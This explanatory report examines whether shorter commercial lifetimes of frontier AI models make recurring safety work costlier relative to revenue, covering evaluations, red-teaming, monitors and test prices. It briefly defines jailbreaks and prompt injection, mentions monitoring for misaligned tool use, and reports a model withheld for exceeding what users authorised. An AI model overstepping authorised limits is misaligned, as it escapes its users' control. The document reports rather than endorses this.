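# Safety costs that recur with each AI model, and the shrinking time in which a model earns

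## The argument in five premises, and the terms it needs

A large language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text and other data, then writes, codes and carries out tasks on request. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their most capable models by subscription or by the amount of text processed, and they replace those models often. Before a new model goes on sale, its developer checks whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, trains it to refuse harmful requests, and publishes a report on the tests. Much of this safety work takes money and time before the model brings in any revenue.

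A model's commercial lifetime is the period in which it brings in most of its revenue, before a successor or a rival displaces it. If a model sells for four months instead of twelve, the developer has a third of the time to earn back what it spent on making the model safe to sell, and by then the next model, which needs its own safety work, is due. Developers may respond by spending less on that work. But the cost may be too small relative to revenue to matter, or most of the work may carry over from one model to the next.

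### From pretraining to release

A model begins with pretraining, a long and expensive run in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of data. The resulting base model contains a great deal of knowledge but does not consistently help users or refuse their requests. OpenAI's flagship releases of autumn 2026, GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, illustrate the work needed to turn a base model into a product.

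**Capability tests** measure what dangerous things a model can do. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared the safety policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The most common concerns are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Nine of the twelve policies set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer has to add protections. Developers run the tests during training, before release and sometimes after it. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes two common designs. Testers either compare the new model's scores with those of an older model already judged safe enough, or look for one skill, such as laboratory technique, that experts think novices lack and would need to make a weapon. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI took flaws in the Chrome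 browser and its V8 engine that became public between June and August 2026 and counted how often the model could use them to run code of an attacker's choosing. It succeeded in 53.5% of attempts, against 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to a Spanish-language news report, Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

**Safety post-training** is further training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and behave as intended. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay by a researcher who worked on aligning GPT-3 at OpenAI, describes the classic recipe. Developers collect prompts, have people write good answers and train the model on those answers. Next, people compare several of the model's own answers. Developers train a second model to predict which answer people prefer, and use its scores to reward the first model. Finally, people check the result.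 Each step usually takes some repetition and debugging. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it had also trained the model to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably and to respect safety restrictions.

In **red-teaming**, people or programs attack the model. They try to talk it past its refusals (a jailbreak) or plant instructions in a web page or file that it will read (prompt injection). OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on requests from human attackers and on difficult requests from real use. The developer often has to return to an earlier step because of what the attackers find. Infobae reported that in early tests GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra, and that OpenAI adjusted the limits at which they refuse.

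**Misuse filters** are programs, separate from the model, that screen requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Related monitors track what a model does when it uses tools such as a web browser. OpenAI put a monitor for misaligned behaviour on all tool use by GPT-6 Astra's outside customers, "with significant compute cost".

**Outside testing** is done by people the developer does not employ. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, both tested GPT-6 Astra, and the security firm Irregular tested GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the request of the US government, which wanted time to assess the model's capabilities, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*. The testing window is the time testers have with a model before its release, and some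 testers say theirs has shrunk from weeks to days.

**The system card** is the developer's report on the tests and their results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is more than seventy pages long and covers, among other topics, jailbreaks, health advice, false statements, deception of users, and how easily a monitor can follow the model's reasoning.

**The release decision** comes last, and the developer may decide to withhold the model or release it with restrictions. In late September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not stay well enough within what users had authorised it to do, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale on 17 November with tighter default limits on help with cybersecurity. OpenAI conceded that these limits also hinder some legitimate security research.

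### Fixed and variable cost

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) compares pre-release evaluation to crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys. Suppose a toy maker pays a laboratory $5,000 to test a new toy. The fee is a fixed cost, because it is the same whether the toy sells a thousand copies or a hundred thousand. Plastic and packaging, at perhaps $2 a toy, are a variable cost, because the total rises with every toy sold. If the toy stays in the shops for years and sells 100,000 copies, the test adds five cents to the cost of each. If it is a craze that ends after 10,000 copies, the same fee is spread over fewer toys and adds fifty cents to each.

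The per-model safety cost, F, is the safety spending that a developer must repeat for each released model, however much the model sells. It covers capability tests, red-teaming, safety post-training and the system card. It excludes the cost of running filters and monitors, which depends on how much the model is used. For example, OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-6 Astra uses more computing power the more people use the model, and none once they stop, so a short commercial lifetime does not raise the cost of monitoring relative to sales.

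Some safety spending belongs to no single model. A standing safety cost is one that a developer pays once a period, or once for the whole company, however many models it releases; the salaries of a safety research team are an example. Testing itself mixes the two. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten the tests that researchers run on language models, splits the cost of evaluating K models like this:

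C(K) = C_build + C_refresh(K) + (C_run,1 + C_run,2 + … + C_run,K)

C_build is the cost of constructing the test, C_refresh the cost of keeping it current, and C_run,k the cost of running it on model k. Only C_run,k recurs in full with each model. The survey uses the formula for shortened tests, but the same split fits most safety tests. It also partly weakens the worry about short lifetimes, because a developer that releases more models spreads the cost of building a test over more of them.

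The quantity at issue is the cost share, the per-model safety cost divided by what the model earns in its life:

cost share = F / (r × L)

Here r is monthly revenue and L is the commercial lifetime in months. If L falls from twelve to four while F and r stay the same, the cost share triples.

Safety work also has a delay cost, which is the revenue a developer gives up because a model comes out later. This cost can be large even where F is small. A company with millions of paying customers may lose more from a month's wait than it spends on all the tests. A small developer with few customers loses little by waiting, but the tests themselves may be a large expense for it. A shorter testing window therefore does not prove that a developer is short of money for tests.

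### Generations and point releases

"A new model" can mean a model generation or a point release. A model generation is a newly pretrained base model together with the releases derived from it. A point release is a further-trained version of an existing base model, sold as a new model. Customers may see little difference, since both come with a new name and a price. The developer avoids the expense of pretraining with a point release, but the extra training still changes the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) and therefore its behaviour.

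The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes how developers today train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and then deploy it. The evaluation holds for the frozen version, so in principle evaluators have to start again when the developer updates the model. Two OpenAI documents from October 2026 show how this works for small updates. *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers GPT-6.1 Terra under an existing card, but has its own sections on jailbreaks, prompt injection and alignment. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) is a separate card for an update that did not change the models' names.

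Version numbers are at best a rough guide to whether a release is a new model, because developers do not always disclose whether it rests on fresh pretraining. Two product names can also refer to the same model. According to *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a round-up by the software site TecAdmin, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as its Claude Fable 5.2, but has fewer safeguards and is available only to organisations that pass a vetting process.

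The distinction affects how much a short lifetime matters. A base model may keep earning through three or four point releases, each of which is sold for only a few months. Revenue from all of those releases can then cover the safety costs that a developer pays once for the generation. Only the costs that recur with every release have to be recovered within a few months.

### The five premises

The argument that short lifetimes squeeze safety work has five steps:

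1. Commercial lifetimes are shrinking, and now run to months.
2. Developers must redo much of their safety work for each model.
3. Safety work therefore takes a larger share of what each model earns.
4. A larger share leads firms to do less safety work.
5. Reuse of earlier work and automation do not offset this.

Whether model lifetimes are shrinking and whether safety work recurs with each model are factual questions, but developers publish little of the data needed to answer them, least of all revenue by model. The claim that safety costs take a growing share of revenue is arithmetic, but it follows from those facts only if monthly revenue doesn't rise enough to offset the shorter lifetime. If a model sells for a third as long but earns three times as much a month, the same safety costs take the same share of its revenue as before.

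Premise 4 is a different kind of premise because it concerns incentives. A firm can keep paying a rising cost because its customers or the law require it, or because an accident would cost more. It can also release fewer models, which gives each one a longer life. The claim about reuse and automation is mostly technical. It depends on how much of the last model's safety work still holds for the next, and how much of the rest can be automated. Incentives matter here too, because a developer that saves money through automation can spend it on more tests or keep it.

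All five premises must hold for the conclusion to follow. Even if the conclusion is true, the premises could be false, since developers might cut safety work for reasons unrelated to how long a model sells.

### Who has made the argument

No single author appears to have published the whole argument, which combines parts from several writers. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* comes closest. An alignment tax is any extra cost of making an AI system behave as intended, and the essay separates three kinds: lost performance, development expense, and time to deployment. The last two correspond closely to per-model safety cost and delay cost. The essay argues that most of the development expense did not depend on the size of the model, that each day of delay cost sales, and that firms in a competitive market could not afford high alignment taxes unless someone enforced common standards. It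 also notes that reuse had already shortened the work.

The author compares a fixed amount of alignment work for every generation with the cost of developing the model. This comparison leaves out the model's commercial lifetime. If automated alignment work would cost 1% of development, even a 1,000% tax, which adds ten times that amount, would bring the total to only 11%. That figure doesn't depend on how long the model sells, because lifetime matters only when the cost is compared with revenue.

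Other writers make single steps of the argument. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that the pace of development and the price of computing together put pressure on the people who test models, but it does not connect either to what a model earns. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026) covers turnover in the models researchers use, not revenue. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a developer that will accept safety measures up to a fixed total setback to its own aims. If this is right, the developer will accept fewer measures when each one sets back its aims more, which is close to premise 4.

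Economists have modelled a related mechanism. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two firms that each choose whether to deploy a possibly unsafe system immediately or test it for a period first. The firm that deploys first wins a larger share of the market, so both may deploy too early even when they would earn more together by waiting. The model includes neither recurring safety costs nor a short selling life, so a firm in it could rush out a product that it expected to sell for decades.

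## How long a model earns money

Because the large developers do not publish revenue by model, outsiders have to time commercial lifetimes in other ways. There are four clocks, all counted from the day of release:

- Time to the next release runs until the developer brings out a successor.
- Time at the top runs until another model scores higher in a ranking of capability.
- Age of revenue is how old the models are that bring in a developer's current sales.
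- Time to retirement runs until the developer stops selling the model.

Different ways of measuring a model's life can produce very different results for the same company. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. For 61 days it led the capability index kept by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 98 days after GPT-5, and GPT-5.2 126 days after GPT-5. Throughout that time OpenAI kept selling GPT-4o, which was already fifteen months old when GPT-5 came out.

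### Time to the next release

Release dates are public, so this is the easiest clock to read. Segreto (2026), in *The Release Clock*, a newsletter article, dated 67 flagship releases by seven developers between March 2023 and July 2026. The average gap in days between one developer's releases roughly halved each year at Anthropic, and fell almost as fast at OpenAI:

| Developer | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-July |
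|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 116 | 55 | 29 |
| OpenAI | 103 | 52 | 35 |

For all seven developers together, the average gap between model releases fell from 38 days in 2023 to 8 in the first half of 2026. Much of that fall comes from new entrants. When more companies each release a model every month or two, the combined gap shrinks even if no company releases models faster.

Averages of about a month also mix products that do not replace one another. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper mid-size model, twelve days after Claude Opus 4.6, and went on selling both. The time each model spent as the newest in its own line can be worked out from the release dates that Epoch AI lists:

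| Model | Released | Successor | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | Opus 4.1 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | Opus 4.5 | 111 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | Opus 4.6 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | Opus 4.7 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | Opus 4.8 | 42 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | GPT-5.1 | 98 |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 28 |
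| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.4 | 84 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 49 |

The table leaves out GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model. The Opus models lasted 74 days on average and the GPT-5 models 65, about twice as long as the gaps in the wider count. The Opus gaps did not shrink steadily. They ranged from 70 to 111 days until the last, which was 42 days.

A stricter count gives similar figures. *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026), from the website SwiftAlerts, counted major versions but not minor point releases, so that a developer could not look faster by renumbering. In the year to June 2026, Anthropic released six major versions, or one every 61 days, and OpenAI released five, or one every 73 days. Since 2023, Anthropic's yearly rate had roughly tripled and OpenAI's had more than doubled.

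SwiftAlerts found no such speed-up at the other three developers it tracked. Google's release rate stayed level through 2025 and then jumped in the second quarter of 2026, which SwiftAlerts interprets as catching up. Segreto's count, however, shows Google's average gap between releases widening in 2026, so the two sources disagree on whether Google sped up or slowed down. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, made two major releases in the year and showed no acceleration. SwiftAlerts counted no releases from Meta. Both sources say Meta had released no frontier model since Llama 4 in April 2025, but they miss Muse Spark, which Meta released on 8 April 2026. Meta's gap was therefore about a year, which is still a slowdown.

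There are also signs that the acceleration has levelled off. The investor Tunguz tracked monthly releases by the major developers from November 2025 and found no upward trend. OpenAI released flagship models in July, September and November 2026, about two months apart, compared with a shorter average gap earlier in the year. The wait before November was partly because OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra over its behaviour.

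A short gap between releases is partly a choice. SwiftAlerts points out that a faster pace could come from more funding, better management or a decision to ship more often. Segreto argues that developers have little choice, because any that slowed down would lose customers to a rival within a quarter, but gives no figures. Meta's accounts for its year without a frontier release would do little to test this claim, because Meta earns most of its money from advertising.

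### Time at the top of the rankings

A rival's model can cut a model's commercial lifetime short even if its developer has no successor ready. Epoch AI combines results from more than fifty tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and records which model has the highest score at any time. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen models had led since, according to the count that Epoch published in July with *The Epoch Brief* (2026), for a median of about seven weeks and always for less than a hundred days.

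| Model | Reached the top | Days at the top |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 352 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 98 |
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 96 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 84 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 61 |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 58 |

Most of the decline happened at once, when GPT-4 stopped being the only model of its class. After that, the longest leads shortened more slowly, from between 84 and 98 days for models that took the lead in 2024 to about 60 days for those that took it in 2025. GPT-5.5 Pro took the lead on 23 April 2026 and still held it when Epoch made the count.

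When a model lost first place, its developer often lost no customers to a rival, because the new leader was also its own. Three of the five longest leads after GPT-4's ended when OpenAI released another model: o1 overtook o1-mini, GPT-5 overtook o3-pro, and GPT-5 Pro overtook GPT-5. GPT-5 Pro, a premium version of GPT-5, scored 150.5 against GPT-5's 150.0.

Epoch counts any increase as a change of leader, however small, and says that several leads would be somewhat longer if it counted only statistically significant ones. In June 2026, the news site ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken first place from GPT-5.5 Pro, by 161 points to 160. After Epoch added more data and recalculated, GPT-5.5 Pro led again by 0.3 points. Each score has a margin of error several points wide. Tunguz counted only increases of three points or more on a different index, run by the benchmarking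 firm Artificial Analysis, and found a median of about three and a half months between them, roughly double Epoch's seven weeks.

Small differences in score may matter less to buyers as more developers reach the frontier. In July 2026 the top three models on that index came from three companies and scored within three points of one another, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). Six developers had a model above 50 points, up from two in early June. When scores are this close, a model can keep its customers after losing first place, and even the developer of the top model can have to cut its price.

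### What GPT-5 earned in four months

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that AI companies lose money each year even though each of their models makes money. Dubach, in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*, quotes his example of a model that cost $100 million to train in 2023 and then brought in $200 million. The company still runs a loss because by then it is paying for a much more expensive successor. The argument depends on the model selling for long enough, and Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) tested it on GPT-5 in *Can AI companies become profitable?* Epoch AI published their analysis, a collaboration with the newsletter Exponential View, and discloses commercial relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic.

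OpenAI does not break down its revenue by model, so one estimate of GPT-5's earnings counts everything the company sold while GPT-5 was its flagship, from 7 August to 11 December 2025. OpenAI's monthly revenue first passed $1 billion in July and reached about $1.7 billion by the end of the year, so it took in roughly $6 billion over those four months. Computing to run the models for users cost about $4 billion, leaving a gross profit of about $2 billion. Salaries, marketing and administration used up nearly all of that.

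They compare this gross profit with what OpenAI spent on research and development between the release of its earlier model o3 in April and that of GPT-5 in August, which was about $5 billion, more than twice as much. At a gross profit of half a billion dollars a month, OpenAI would have needed about ten months to recover that spending, or somewhat less if revenue kept growing. They think competition ended GPT-5's tenure. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably surpassed it within about three months.

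Both figures are rough. The $2 billion includes profit from GPT-4o and everything else OpenAI sold, so it overstates GPT-5's own profit. The $5 billion leaves out earlier research that went into GPT-5 and includes some that will help its successors. Sevilla and colleagues published the estimate in January 2026 and corrected it in March, after people familiar with the matter gave them new information about computing costs. They remain confident that GPT-5 did not pay for itself in its four months, and the gap is large enough that a fair amount of error would not change that conclusion.

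But in their figures, revenue continues after a model's tenure ends. OpenAI took in about $1.7 billion in December, the month GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-5, and about $2.1 billion in February. ChatGPT subscribers pay the same monthly fee when OpenAI changes the model. Only customers who pay by the amount of text processed choose a model by name, and even they often move to the same company's next one. The four months are how long GPT-5 was OpenAI's main product, and they are a poor guide to how long its customers kept paying.

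### The age of the models that sell

The third clock comes closest to the definition of commercial lifetime because it measures revenue. The only figure for it comes from Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October. According to *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak, models less than six months old account for more than 80% of "last quarter's revenue" in the prospectus.

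It is not clear whether that was the second quarter or the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that full third-quarter accounts were not ready in time for the filing. But the prospectus does include some data up to 30 September, such as the share of revenue from Anthropic's five largest customers, which Muppidi and Hirsch (2026) report in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement*.

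Anthropic has been growing so fast that new models would bring in most of its revenue even if nobody ever stopped using an old one, so the 80% need not mean that customers abandon models within months. Yeni Şafak gives growth of 145% in the second quarter and 45% in the third. If revenue in the first quarter was 100, it was 245 in the second and 355 in the third. If the 80% is for the third quarter, the models more than six months old at the end of September are those released before April, which earned the 100 in the first quarter. If they had still earned 100 in the third quarter, newer models would have made up 72% of that quarter's revenue.

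The real share is above 80%, so older models earned less than 71 of the 355. Their revenue fell by at least 29% in two quarters. At that rate, a model would lose half its sales in about a year. The true decline could be much faster, since "more than 80%" could mean 81% or 95%. It could also be slower if Anthropic measures a model's age on the day of each sale instead of at the end of the quarter, because a model released in February would then still count as new in July. The second quarter would need different numbers, but revenue was growing even faster then, and growth would again explain much of the share.

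This is also only one figure from one developer, whose revenue for the first half of the year was nearly fourteen times that of the year before. Without an earlier figure for comparison, it cannot show that lifetimes are shrinking.

Dean W. Ball, a writer on AI policy and former White House adviser, wrote in June 2026 that developers recoup a significant fraction of a model's training cost in the few months after release when it is broadly available (quoted by the software developer Willison, 2026). After that, he writes, the model falls behind the frontier, competitors appear and margins shrink, so each week of delay is "eating into the narrow window" in which a developer can make its finances work. Ball was objecting to US government limits on who could buy frontier models. In the quoted passage, he describes the cost of delay and does not discuss developers cutting their own safety work.

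Ball gives no figures, but some evidence supports the claim. Open models, which anyone can download, trail closed ones by only about four months, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Yeni Şafak cites, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September 2026. But revenue can hold up even when margins collapse, if customers keep buying at a lower price or buy more because of it. The cost share is safety spending as a share of revenue, so losing a price premium would raise it by less than Ball's account of lost profit might suggest.

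### Time to retirement

Models often stay on sale long after they stop being the newest. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it powered ChatGPT from the middle of that year into 2025, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-4o (May 2024)*. Sevilla and colleagues include it among the products OpenAI was still selling in late 2025, when it was about nineteen months old. That is more than four times as long as GPT-5 was the flagship.

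A model's retirement date sets only an upper limit on its commercial lifetime, because the model may earn very little for a long time before its developer withdraws it. A developer may keep an old model available for a few business customers who have built software around it, or for users who prefer its manner. OpenAI has not published what GPT-4o earned in its second year. OpenAI also kept changing the model. Epoch's list includes versions from November 2024, January 2025 and March 2025, all sold as GPT-4o, so the product on sale in late 2025 was not quite the one OpenAI released in May 2024.

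### When the successor is built on the same base

GPT-4o's later versions complicate all four measures of how long a model lasts, because it is unclear whether a model's life ends when a point release built on the same base replaces it.

The length of GPT-5's earning life depends on which later version is taken to end it. If every new version ends a life, GPT-5's lasted 98 days, until GPT-5.1. Sevilla and colleagues count GPT-5.1 as part of the same life, which they end after 126 days with GPT-5.2. They admit that this may look odd, since the name suggests another version of GPT-5. But GPT-5.2 had a new knowledge cutoff (the date after which a model has seen no training data) and was reportedly "built on a new architecture", so they infer that it might rest on a different base model. If they are wrong, the GPT-5 generation was still earning after 210 days, when GPT-5.4 arrived on 5 March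 2026, and perhaps for longer.

Sevilla and colleagues recalculated whether the generation had paid for itself, this time including GPT-5.2. Gross profit rose to about $4 billion by early March, but development cost rose to more than $7 billion because GPT-5.2 took extra work. They thought the three models together might still break even after another three months of sales. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 one day before they published the correction. Whether the generation got those three months depends on whether GPT-5.4 shares a base with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has not disclosed.

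A new version of a model built without new pretraining can reasonably be counted as either a new life or an extension of the old one. The old model's tests no longer describe the developer's main product, which favours counting a new life. But the developer has not paid for pretraining again, and most of its customers still pay as before, which favours counting an extension.

It is better to give each safety cost its own lifetime. If a generation sells for seven months through three releases, the developer has seven months of revenue to cover work done once on the base model, but only a little over two months of revenue to cover each round of tests that it must repeat for every release.

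Public data cover only the shorter lifetime, that of an individual release. The counts by SwiftAlerts and Segreto both include releases such as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 but don't establish whether these used new pretraining. Segreto attributes part of the recent halving to developers selling smaller updates between annual flagships instead of saving everything for the flagship, a change they can make only once. To the extent that this is right, OpenAI and Anthropic have split the same generation into more releases, and the generation may be earning money for as long as it did before.

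## Which safety costs come back with every model

OpenAI and Anthropic now replace their flagship models about every two months. They carry over a good deal of their safety work from one model to the next. If they had to start from nothing each time, a model's short selling life would leave little revenue to pay for the work. Safety work has four separate costs, and some recur more than others.

To test whether a model can break into a computer network, engineers first have to choose targets, set up machines for the model to attack and write a scoring program. They then run the test on the new model and read the results. If the results are bad, the developer has to repair the model or its filters and test again. The engineers also have to refresh the test when models solve nearly all of it or its answers have leaked into their training data.

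The formula in *Are We Testing Too Much?* covers building, refreshing and running but not repair, because the survey is about measurement. With repair added, the safety cost that belongs to one model, number k, is:

F_k = C_run,k + C_repair,k

The cost of building and refreshing tests mostly falls outside F_k. A developer refreshes its tests when models become too capable for them, so the cost depends on how capable the models become. A developer that reached a given level of ability in one release would need the same new tests as one that got there in six smaller ones.

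The table gives the usual timing of each cost, inferred from what developers report having redone for recent models.

| Work | Building | Refreshing | Running | Repairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Once | When models near full marks | Every model, often several versions of it | When a high score calls for stronger safeguards |
| Red-teaming | Once, for tools and a team | When attackers find new methods | Every model | Most models |
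| Safety post-training | Once, for the recipe and much of the data | When abilities or policies change | Every model | Most models |
| Misuse filters | Once | When abilities rise or attackers adapt | Every model, to check that they still hold | When testers find a gap |
| Outside testing | Once, for the testers' methods | When models outgrow the tests | Most major releases | Falls on the developer |
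| System card | Once, for the format | When policies change | Every model | Rarely |

### What Anthropic redid for Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 as an upgrade to Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes both new and old work, and the two are fairly easy to tell apart.

| Done again for Opus 5.5 | Carried forward |
|---|---|
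| Tests of help with chemical and biological weapons | Biological safeguards, from Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 |
| Tests of AI research ability, with outside testers | Policy on which cyber requests to block, from Opus 5 |
| Cyber tests | Overall rating of the risk from misaligned behaviour, from a Risk Report of August 2026 |
| Standard tests on harmful requests, user wellbeing, child safety, bias and elections | The ability thresholds |
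| Tests of the model as an agent: malicious tasks, prompt injection, a simulated influence campaign | |

Nearly all of Anthropic's measurements of Opus 5.5 were new, and the results allowed it to reuse earlier decisions and equipment. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 on the new biology tests and showed several of the same weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold for help with novel weapons. If Opus 5.5 had scored far higher, the existing safeguards might not have been enough.

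Anthropic had relied on the same kind of comparison for Opus 5 in July. Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Opus 5*, a system card review in his newsletter, that Anthropic treated the model as past every threshold that earlier models had passed. Where Mythos had fallen short, Anthropic judged Opus 5 roughly similar and concluded that it fell short too. This reduces argument about where the new model stands, but Anthropic still needs the new model's scores.

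An old judgement can also go out of date without any new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published three weeks before the one for Opus 5.5, raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". It did so because of incidents in cyber evaluations, which Anthropic had discussed in the August Risk Report. Anthropic could then apply the new rating to Opus 5.5 without justifying it again, so the report is a standing cost that covers several models.

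Smaller updates go through safety testing too. In October 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna without renaming them, and its card for the update still has separate sections on users under 18, images, jailbreaks spread over several messages, prompt injection, physical and mental health, false statements, and whether the models obey restrictions and warnings. The list shows that the testing was broad, but it is little guide to what the testing cost. Many of these tests are fixed sets of prompts that a computer can send and mark with little human help, so repeating thirty of them may cost less than one exercise with human experts.

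Developers have to repeat safety testing when a model's weights change, but they can test products that share the same weights largely together. GPT-5.5 Pro is GPT-5.5 with a much larger allowance of computing power, and according to Mowshowitz's *GPT 5.5*, OpenAI tested the Pro version separately only where it thought the difference mattered. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) likewise describes two products with one underlying model, so Anthropic has to check two sets of safeguards but only one model's abilities.

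### What one run costs

The best itemised prices for running tests are now old. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, describe their work on a public collection of more than seventy tests, which they built with the UK's AI Security Institute and the Vector Institute. They estimated what three of the tests cost to run once, at the prices that model providers charged on 23 April 2025:

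| Test | GPT-4.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 3.2 90B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | $81.27 | $1.09 | $0.57 |
| Cybench (hacking tasks) | $197.14 | $1.57 | $2.26 |
| GAIA Level 3 (long assistant tasks) | $1,265.02 | $9.37 | $15.11 |

GPT-4.5 cost about 135 times as much as DeepSeek-R1 on the assistant tasks. The gap comes from the price of the model, so frontier developers face much larger bills than developers of small, cheap models. Even so, $197 for a hacking test is trivial for a company like OpenAI.

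A model can answer the same question differently on each attempt, so testers repeat the test and average the scores, which raises the cost. Epoch AI runs many of its benchmarks between 8 and 16 times on each model. Developers also test more than one version. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested two partly trained snapshots for dangerous abilities as well as the finished model, according to Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 4.6*.

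Safeguards double the work again, because developers need to test a model both before and after adding them, as Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025). The first round measures what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards, and the second checks whether the safeguards work. To show why one round is too few, the researchers gave four models a multiple-choice test of hazardous chemistry, then rewrote the questions as requests an attacker might make. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70–75% of the test questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. The researchers had no access to the models without safeguards, so they used the chemistry test as a stand-in for the first round. As of July 2025, OpenAI had reported both rounds for o1, Anthropic only the first for its Claude 3 and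 3.5 models, and Google only the second for Gemini 1.5.

Testing three versions ten times each, with and without safeguards, takes sixty runs. At the April 2025 list price, sixty runs of the hacking test on GPT-4.5 would have cost about $12,000. A developer would pay less on its own hardware, because the list price includes a margin.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) combined Epoch AI's records of how much text each model processed in a benchmark with historical prices from April 2024 to November 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten a year. But the price of running the best model at the time rose by a factor of three to eighteen a year, because the best models were larger and wrote much longer reasoning before answering. In the paper's example, if the price of computation falls tenfold but one more point of accuracy takes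 a hundred times as much computation, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

The second trend is the relevant one for safety testing, since the model under test is usually at or near the frontier. If those rates had continued for the eighteen months to October 2026, the sixty hacking runs would cost between $60,000 and $900,000. That range is rough because the trend for the best models rests on only five to seven models per benchmark, none of the benchmarks is a safety test, and GPT-4.5 was an expensive model to start from. But the data also leave out the newest tests, in which a model works on a long task with tools, and Gundlach and colleagues describe those as becoming prohibitively expensive. OpenAI spent about $3,000 a task to run one version of its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

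In a May 2025 talk, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier (2025), who has studied AI prices for Epoch AI, estimated that a thorough and timely evaluation of new abilities costs "perhaps on the order of millions of dollars per year". Reasoning models score higher the more a tester spends on running them, so finding the limit of what a model can do is expensive. He counts the cost by year and by ability, so a developer with six releases a year need not pay six times as much if it pays for full testing only when an ability looks new.

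Those figures are outsiders' prices for single tests or, in Cottier's case, an outsider's guess. Anthropic's prospectus puts computing and infrastructure costs at $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. That figure covers the whole company and doesn't show how much Anthropic spent on the safety of any one model.

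### New tests for abler models

Building a test can cost far more than running it. Abbas and colleagues organise volunteers into groups of five to ten engineers under one project manager, and each group gets five weeks to add tests that other researchers have already published to the collection. The engineers mostly translate the tests into a common format and check that the scores come within five percentage points of the original ones. Often they don't, because the original researchers didn't report some setting. Whenever a test changes, someone has to repeat the manual checks.

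Designing a harder test from scratch can be expensive. A client asked the testing company EquiStamp to build a "hard mode" of a popular cyber benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that his team would have to buy such flaws on the exploit market for $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments. Ten flaws would cost $500,000 to $1 million before anyone ran the test. A flaw also stops being useful for the test once it becomes public, because later models may have been trained on descriptions of it.

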